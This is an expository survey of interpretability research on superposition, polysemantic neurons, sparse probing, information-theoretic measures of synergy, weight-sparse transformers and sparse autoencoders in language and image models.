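Five neurons can form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. In the last row, one active neuron therefore narrows the possibilities to four features, and the other active neuron identifies which of the four is present. Testing either neuron alone would show a puzzling mixture of features. The code is a joint state but not a conjunction, because when only one feature is present at a time, adding the two neurons' activations and applying a threshold identifies it.

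The hidden ReLU only restricts this network, which learns to avoid the restriction when it can. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the nonlinearity. The direct method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. The researchers gave the 40 neurons 100 features. When the features were always present, each neuron served one feature. When they were present only 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have neurons to themselves.

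Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from that one feature, and the others would appear only in its weaker activations. This could explain why a description based on a neuron's top examples can look right but predict its other activations badly.

In a transformer, the MLP activations have a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons, though superposition can prevent it. The MLP output and the residual stream have no privileged basis, so features there should be no more likely to line up with the axes than with any other directions. Superposition can occur in all three places, since it requires only more features than dimensions.

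The prediction is nearly right for the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models. For each target, such as a unit in another model or a grammatical property, they picked the single axis that correlated with it best on some inputs and measured the correlation on others. They then repeated this after rotating the space. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. For linguistic features, they beat random axes by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. A rotation trained to find the best axes did far better than either, so most of the structure lies off the original axes.

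The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training, which suggests that the training procedure causes it. De Varda and colleagues suspect Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides some evidence. It describes a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before calculating the scaling. This change all but eliminated the extreme activations that transformers otherwise develop, which shows that Adam can favor particular axes, but an extreme activation is not necessarily a feature.

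### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each aligned with one neuron, whose directions are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. They therefore define superposition as requiring that the feature directions overlap and that one decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

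*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that chance can also put two features on one neuron, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The weights are random before training, so each feature has some neuron that happens to respond to it most. If training penalises activity spread over many neurons, that neuron's response grows relative to the others until it alone carries the feature. With m neurons, the probability that two features start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, about n²/(2m) pairs start on the same neuron. In half of these, the two features have weights of opposite sign, so the ReLU at the output can separate them and they still share the neuron after training.

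A layer of m neurons that learns n features should have about n²/4m neurons that carry more than one feature. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and simulations over this range agreed. However, each simulated input contained only one feature, so features that shared a neuron never interfered with each other. If features had often occurred together, the interference should have broken up many of the shared neurons.

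Adding neurons is one way to test whether polysemantic neurons arise by chance or from a shortage of neurons. If shortage were the only cause, they should disappear once there were as many neurons as features. Under the chance account, they would only gradually become rarer, and 256 features would need about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks with more neurons had more single-feature neurons and made smaller errors. The improvement slowed sharply once neurons outnumbered features, which fits the shortage account. But many neurons already carried a single feature before that point, so the number of neurons isn't the only factor.

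Retraining from different random weights also tests whether features share a neuron by chance, since chance pairings should change from run to run. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition produces more regular groupings, because the groupings depend on which features occur together. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, where they interfere least. Features that always occur together tended to point at right angles to each other, or in neighbouring directions if there was no room.

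This also helps distinguish superposition from a third cause, in which a neuron combines features because they are useful together. Such features should often appear in the same input, whereas features that share a neuron through superposition should rarely do so. This contrast no longer holds when the network has very little room. If two features a and b usually occur together and the toy network has room for only one direction, it stores their normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, and loses their difference. A unit on that direction responds to both features, but no decoder can recover them separately, so they are not in superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition.

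Some apparent polysemanticity may come from the way researchers count features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs expressing different concepts can share a word. A neuron that activates on "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money may seem to carry two concepts when it is only responding to one spelling.

These tests are hard to apply to a real language model because nobody has a full list of its features or knows how often each occurs, so the evidence for superposition is mostly indirect. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that features for these meanings would be very sparse. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises experiments in which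 early layers held many features in superposition while middle layers had some dedicated neurons. Both observations fit the toy models but don't rule out the other causes.

### Training networks to use single units

If superposition results from training, a different kind of training might prevent it. Elhage and colleagues removed it from their toy networks by penalising the total activation of the hidden layer, but the networks then made larger errors. This type of penalty also helps cause the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe, so neurons can still be polysemantic after superposition is removed.

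In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections in transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of non-zero weights from almost all at the start to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The zeros also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates would make most of the zero weights non-zero again.

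To see whether this made the networks easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections (non-zero weights) as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the network was using them.

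In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual coordinates elsewhere in the network) and nine connections. One MLP neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. "Quotation mark present" and "type of quotation mark" therefore each have their own neuron, as in a dedicated code.

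Gao and colleagues ran a stricter check on a circuit that counts nested brackets. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the network to close too few brackets. They confirmed this in the full network and found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. This figure overstates the computation needed to avoid superposition, because part of it comes from engineering problems. Current chips handle scattered zeros badly, and many neurons stop working during training. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights also makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but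 Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

Researchers have also tried to study dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task. This suggests that the two models represent some features in corresponding ways, but it doesn't show that the dense model keeps those features in single neurons.

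*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from units to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Even in the sparse models, some units remain polysemantic. Only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit kept a single meaning across all the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though this happened much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks might remove this overlap, or that a little superposition across small groups of units may be a better way to compute.

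## Measuring how many neurons must be read together

The toy models and the weight-sparse transformers suggest that networks spread features over small groups of neurons. Researchers have tried to measure how large these groups are in two ways. Some limit a probe to a few neurons, then measure how its accuracy changes as they add more. Others use information theory to calculate how much of a layer's information comes from single neurons and how much requires reading several together.

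### Probes limited to k neurons

An ordinary linear probe reads a whole layer, so its success doesn't reveal how many neurons it needed. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that can give weight to at most k neurons. Such a probe predicts that a feature is present when

w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k + b > 0

where a₁ to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons. If accuracy is already high at k = 1, one neuron is enough to read the feature. If it climbs slowly, the information is spread out.

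Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because each MLP layer of the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons, which form about 1.4 billion groups of three. A quick method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs when the feature is present and when it is absent, and takes the top k. A slower one fits a probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits and repeats. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best group among the neurons that pass an initial filter. In every case they then fitted a fresh classifier to the chosen neurons and calculated its F1 score on new text.

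They looked for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of neurons that had to be read together depended heavily on the kind of feature.

In early layers they studied compound words such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their parts. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words, such as "social media" or "national security". On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. The number of neurons needed, k, therefore depends on both the feature and the examples it must be distinguished from.

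In middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to identify the general context of a passage. Some neurons were active almost only in French text, others in Go code or US patent documents. Only the larger models had single neurons that closely matched facts about people, such as their occupation. Sparse probes did poorly at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe was detecting signs of a surprising continuation rather than falsehood itself.

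On average, reading a feature took fewer neurons in larger models, but the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a broad feature can also take more neurons to read in a larger model, because the model represents it in finer detail. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting.

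In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) had already done something similar for image networks, using the Broden images from Network Dissection. For each concept, they learned a weighted combination of all the units in a layer and compared it with the best single unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 76% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88% at deciding whether the concept appeared in the image. Most of the exceptions had too few examples to learn from; on the second task, 103 of the 133 exceptions had at most 20 training images that contained the concept.

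To see how many of the layer's 256 units each kind of concept needed, the researchers kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained.

| Task | Kind of concept | Units at which performance levelled off or peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | materials, object parts | 8 |
| Marking pixels | objects | 16 |
| Marking pixels | colours | 128 |
| Recognising the concept in an image | scenes | about 15 |
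| Recognising the concept in an image | most other kinds | up to 50 |

These figures are rough. Choosing units by the size of their weights doesn't guarantee the best group, so a smaller group might do equally well. For materials and parts, performance fell again beyond eight units. A probe can always give extra units zero weight, so the fall must come from the probe's training, which Fong and Vedaldi describe as unstable for these concepts. But as in language models, most concepts take several units, though far fewer than the whole layer.

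### What the number k leaves open

If a probe does badly with one neuron and well with three, the feature may be in superposition, with three polysemantic neurons that identify it only together, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" could add up three of these. If the feature is a union, such as "athlete", researchers can check which neurons are active together, since each athlete should activate the neuron for only one sport. This check doesn't work for a feature that requires all its parts at once, such as "living female soccer player".

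The number k can also be much smaller than the number of neurons that carry the feature, because a sparse probe selects only enough neurons to read it. If five neurons are copies of one another, the probe uses one and leaves out the other four.

A more serious limit is that the probe is linear, so even with both neurons it can get at most three of the four rows of the exclusive-or code for "plural" right. In practice it would do worse, because logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, gives both neurons a weight of zero here. Any other weights increase its average error. The initial filter would also probably exclude these neurons before the probe is fitted. Each has the same average activation on plurals as on singulars, so the filter would rank them with neurons unrelated to grammar, and the method couldn't distinguish a feature stored this way from one the layer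 lacks.

A nonlinear probe can read an exclusive-or code in a network, but it may also compute the exclusive-or itself from simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained a model to predict Othello moves and found that only nonlinear probes could recover the colour of the piece on each square. Later work found that the model linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. A piece is black if exactly one of two statements is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or White is about to move. Colour is thus an exclusive-or of two simpler features, and the nonlinear probe could compute it from them.

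Reading a feature accurately from a neuron doesn't establish that the model uses that neuron either. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to zero, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, with little change on other text. This is evidence that the models use the neuron, though in the largest one other neurons plainly contribute a lot to predicting French. When they ablated single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, the model's answers to questions about those facts hardly changed. Either earlier layers had already computed the fact and these neurons only reflected it, or other neurons compensated for the loss.

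### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory avoids the restriction to weighted sums because it measures dependence of any form. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable Y:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ 1/p(y)

If plural and singular are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The mutual information between a neuron A and the feature Y is the average amount by which observing A reduces that uncertainty, as Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, define it:

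I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

In the exclusive-or code, A gives 0 bits about the feature, B gives 0 bits, and the two together give 1 bit.

Subtracting the sum of what each neuron gives separately from what the neurons give together can miss information that is available only from the group. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, show this with a target made of two independent bits. Two neurons each carry a copy of the first bit. Each also carries a random bit of its own, and the exclusive-or of these two random bits is the target's second bit. Each neuron alone gives 1 bit about the target and the pair gives 2, so the difference is zero, even though the second bit is available only from the pair. This happens because the sum counts the copied bit twice, which cancels out the bit that only the pair provides.

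Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition to keep these contributions apart. It divides the information into a redundant part R, which either neuron provides by itself, a unique part for each neuron, U_A and U_B, and a synergistic part S, which only the pair provides:

I(A;Y) = R + U_A

I(B;Y) = R + U_B

I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

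Researchers can calculate the three quantities on the left from the data. The right side has four unknowns, so in general the equations don't determine them. But some simple cases have only one solution if none of the parts can be negative.

| Code | A alone | B alone | Both | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
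| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 − R | 0.5 − R | equal to R |

Two copies give one bit of pure redundancy, and the exclusive-or code gives one bit of pure synergy. The equations don't fully determine the values for the weighted-sum code, which is the kind a linear probe reads best. It may contain half a bit of synergy or none, depending on how one defines redundancy.

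The result also depends on which neurons one includes, as with neuron C earlier. When Griffith and Koch add a third source equal to the exclusive-or of the other two, none of the information requires reading sources together anymore.

### Averaging over a whole layer

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the decomposition to put a number on a layer. With three or more neurons, the parts include mixtures, such as information that one can get either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. For each part α, let Π(α) be its size in bits and m(α) the smallest number of neurons that gives access to it. In the mixture just described, m is 1. The layer's representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by size:

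C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(layer;Y)

If single neurons provide all the information, C is 1. If the information is available only from all n neurons at once, C is n. For two neurons the formula becomes

C = (R + U_A + U_B + 2S) / I(A,B;Y)

Because C is an average, identifying a particular label can take more than C neurons.

Applying this to a real network requires changing the network. When activations can take any value, almost every input produces its own activation vector, which in principle identifies the input and therefore its label. The mutual information between a layer and the label is then at its maximum even before training, so it is uninformative. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this by limiting each neuron they analysed to four or eight possible values during and after training.

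They trained a seven-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave three successive layers only five neurons each so that they could calculate every part. Over 20 training runs, C fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, C in two late layers stayed level for about ten passes through the data and then fell close to 1. The format of the output doesn't seem to explain the fall. When the MNIST network gave its answers in a binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46, C in the hidden layers rose briefly and then dropped below that value.

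This evidence suggests that classifiers begin with information that is hard to get from single neurons and end with information that is easier to get from them. However, the test networks had to be tiny because the number of parts grows very quickly with network size.

| Neurons | Parts in the decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | about 7.8 million |

One way around this is to analyse a random sample of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on five neurons from a layer of ten and again saw C fall during training, but with much more variation. They advise against the method because its estimate can be too low or too high. It may be too low because information that requires reading six neurons together can't be found in five. It may be too high because information that seems to require two of the sampled neurons may also be available from one neuron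 outside the sample, as in Griffith and Koch's example.

Coarse-graining is safer. It merges neurons into groups of d and treats each group as one source with many possible values. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the true complexity then lies within fixed limits:

C(groups) ≤ C(neurons) ≤ d · C(groups)

For ten neurons in five pairs, the upper limit is twice the lower one, so the range is still useful. A layer of 1,000 neurons in five groups would have an upper limit 200 times the lower one.

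Measuring larger layers also takes far more data. Five neurons with eight values each have 32,768 possible joint states. Wibral and colleagues warn that estimating probabilities by counting and then using those estimates in the formulas almost inevitably gives biased results when data are limited. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the training images as the entire population of interest. Researchers can't do this if they want to know how a language model handles text in general.

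### How the choice of redundancy measure changes the answer

To solve the equations, researchers must define redundancy, and their definitions give different results in simple cases. For each possible answer, Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any source gives about it, then average over the answers. In the weighted-sum code, each neuron gives half a bit about "plural" and half a bit about "singular". Redundancy by their measure is therefore half a bit, and the equations then give half a bit of synergy. But the neurons never provide that half bit at the same time, because in every row of the code one neuron determines the answer while the other has the value 1, which fits both answers.

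Ehrlich and colleagues used a different measure, which Makkeh and colleagues introduced in 2021. In effect, it measures what an observer would learn from hearing that at least one of the observed values is correct, but not which. In the first row of the weighted-sum code, the observer would hear "A is 0 or B is 1". This fits one singular row and one plural row, so it doesn't help the observer tell singular from plural. The same is true of the other rows, so redundancy and synergy are both zero.

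In the exclusive-or code this measure gives a negative redundancy. For the singular row where both neurons are off, "A is 0 or B is 0" fits three rows, two of them plural, so the statement makes plural more likely even though the row is singular. Redundancy is log₂(2/3), or about −0.58 bits, and the equations give 0.58 bits unique to each neuron and 0.42 bits of synergy. The same calculation for all the codes gives these complexities.

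| Code | C with Williams and Beer's measure | C with the measure Ehrlich and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Dedicated | 1 | 1.42 |
| Weighted sum | 1.5 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1.42 |

Neither column separates codes that a weighted sum can read from codes that it can't. Williams and Beer's measure assigns synergy to an ordinary weighted sum. The other measure gives a dedicated code the same complexity as an exclusive-or code when the neurons are binary, because it assigns the irrelevant neuron B a share of A's information that the equations then have to cancel. This problem is smaller when neurons have more levels. For an exclusive-or of two eight-level neurons, Ehrlich and colleagues report a complexity of 1.89, while an eight-level dedicated code has a complexity of 1.55.

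The fall in C during training might mean that single-neuron codes replaced joint codes, or that neurons which had been irrelevant to the label came to carry copies of the same information. The two-neuron cases show that either change can lower C. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried a measure of joint information by Reing and colleagues that takes less computation. It fell only early in training and did not decline steadily from layer to layer.

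Researchers are not close to agreeing on a measure. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and show that several properties people want from redundancy are incompatible. One dispute concerns a target that lists two independent bits, one from each source. Williams and Beer's measure gives a full bit of redundancy here, even though the sources share no information. An "identity axiom" forbids this result, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition that works for any number of sources can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's own axioms while keeping every part non-negative.

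### Synergy between attention heads

Despite these problems, synergy can help predict which parts of a network matter. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to copy one input or to compute the exclusive-or of two. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the others in its layer, then removed neurons in order of score. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Training with dropout increased redundancy and made the networks more robust, but the exclusive-or networks still failed quickly once they lost synergistic neurons.

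Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the idea to large language models. They studied whole attention heads or, in one model, experts, which are alternative MLP blocks that the model switches between. As a model wrote a 100-token response to each prompt, they recorded the length (the L2 norm) of every head's output vector at each token. For each pair of heads, the sources were the two lengths at one token, and the target was the pair of lengths at the next. They measured the synergy and redundancy that persisted from token to token, averaged the results over all the pairs that included a given head, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

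In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core and compare it with a similar pattern in the human brain.

They also ablated heads in order from most to least synergistic, which changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to a random set, and adding it to the most redundant heads did the least harm. They also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave better results than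 training a random half or the redundant half. The choice of heads made no significant difference with supervised training on worked solutions.

These interventions show that the ranking picks out important heads, but they are weaker evidence that synergy makes those heads important. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads from the whole model mixes the effect of synergy with that of depth. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layer would separate the two effects.

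The measurements provide even less evidence about whether features lie in joint states of neurons. An output vector can have the same length on two tokens while pointing in completely different directions, so recording only its length leaves out most of what a head transmits. The study also can't detect a joint code among the many coordinates of each head's output. It leaves out the MLP layers, where neurons have their own nonlinear functions, except for the experts, which it treats as single units. The target is the future activity of the same two heads, not a feature such as "plural".

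Measuring only pairs can also miss effects that involve larger groups. If a feature depends on whether an odd number of three heads are active, for example, no pair of them carries any information about it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note more generally that the study's results concern the density of pairwise synergy, not the full range of joint effects. They still regard the study as a model for other research, and argue that people should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. To keep the calculations manageable, they suggest targeting particular parts of the decomposition, using reduced versions of it, averaging over small groups such as triplets, or calculating only the balance between synergy and redundancy.

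The measured synergy also depends on how redundancy is defined. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's definition in their methods, while Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using a simpler one, the smaller of the two sources' mutual information with the target. Both definitions give half a bit of synergy for the weighted-sum code. Griffith and Koch point out that Williams and Beer's measure also gives one bit of synergy when two unconnected wires each copy one bit to the target. Two heads that don't interact, but whose activity persists from one token to the next, are much like those wires, so some of the measured synergy could come from such pairs.

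## Learned directions compared with neurons

Sparse probes and information measures show how many neurons it takes to read a feature, but only for features that researchers have already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, because researchers train one and then try to work out what the directions in its dictionary mean. SAEs became the leading alternative to studying single neurons. More recently, researchers have questioned whether the learned directions are the network's own units, and have found that they can describe how a network performs some tasks just as compactly using neurons.

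### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, usually much longer than the activation vector x that it receives. Its encoder turns x into a list of hidden activations f, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

The directions d_i form the dictionary. Each entry in it therefore has two parts: a weighted sum with a threshold, which determines when the entry is active, and a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the loss for the simplest version:

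L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy x along its original axes, which would reveal nothing new. The directions must all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

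The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose x contains one feature with strength 1, and the SAE already has the right direction for it. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2 rather than at the true strength of 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer versions avoid this. Instead of using this penalty, a top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so simple and complicated inputs get the same number of active entries. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number over a batch of inputs during training, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

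### Why sparsity should favour the network's directions

The toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, in directions 72° apart, shows why this might work. If only feature 2 is present, with value 1, the activation vector is (0.31, 0.95). An SAE with directions along the two axes could rebuild this vector with two active entries and a total activation of 1.26. An SAE with a direction for feature 2 would need only one entry, with an activation of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours the feature's own direction.

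Like the toy network, the encoder can also tell the five features apart by subtracting the overlap between neighbouring directions and rescaling the result.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a more general result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, that the directions are different enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the features occur in every combination of K with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no comparable dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active entries per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs.

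Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalk-tree", would be enough to describe that scene, but describing a lone tree would then take two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk", so it is better to have separate words for the tree and the sidewalk. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all M features should still learn the most common ones, provided it uses the right number of active entries and no feature's presence guarantees another's.

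These theorems assume that the network builds its activations from a fixed list of directions, which is what researchers want to establish. They are useful because they predict what SAEs should find if the assumption is true.

### Early results

The first trials on language models came in 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small transformers. Both groups reported that the entries were easier to interpret than neurons. Some entries were for DNA sequences and legal terms. Cunningham and colleagues scored their entries much as OpenAI had scored neurons.

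Anthropic later trained a dictionary of about 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to transit infrastructure. When researchers held it at five times its maximum activation, the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but the effect of changing an entry depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing entries with similar themes. Successful steering shows only that a direction influences the output, which a mixture of several of the network's own directions could also do.

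### Entries that split, combine and absorb

When an SAE's dictionary is enlarged, existing entries often split. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three entries replaced it, covering letters, digits and encoded text. If SAEs found the network's own units, enlarging the dictionary should add missing units and leave the others unchanged.

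Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving entries between SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They judged how alike two directions were by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In an SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 entries. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these entries to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding entries that did have a close counterpart tended to make its reconstructions worse, because they repeated information the SAE already had.

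Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can represent them all, with two entries active for a blue square. But a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one active entry, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules this case out by requiring that feature strengths vary separately. If blue can be strong while square is weak, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce every blue square. Whether an SAE should learn compounds therefore depends partly on how the network's features vary.

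Leask and colleagues looked for directions that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 49,152 directions of a first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions including those for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the matching original direction from five candidates 73% of the time. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The network might have a direction specific to Einstein that merely overlaps with those for related concepts.

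Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an entry for words starting with L that can stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Sparsity can cause this too. If "lion" contains the "starts with L" and "lion" features at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles, two separate entries have a total activation of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41, which sparsity favors. The "lion" entry then carries the information about the first letter, and the L entry unexpectedly fails to activate for some words that start with L.

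Peng and colleagues found that lost entries can return. In one of their models, the best entry for the prefix "a" became a worse detector as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active entries per input as the largest ones. This suggests that at least some splitting comes from allowing too few active entries.

### Dictionaries from different runs

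A network's own units should not depend on an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

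Peng and colleagues used the same threshold to compare SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained on different texts, but their main comparison used only the decoder directions. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

| What differed between the SAEs | Network | Entries with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | 42% |
| Starting weights | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 entries | 30% |
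| Size: from 4,096 entries to each of five larger sizes | two embedding models | 69% and 73% |
| Training texts | the same two embedding models | 26% to 59% |

The different criteria make the rows hard to compare, but the results may be compatible. The theory predicts that SAEs will learn the same common features but different rare ones, and a dictionary of 4,096 entries has room for fewer rare features than one of 131,072. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that more common entries were more likely to persist, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Similar data alone can't explain the overlap between training texts. When Peng and colleagues used principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, typically only about 1% matched.

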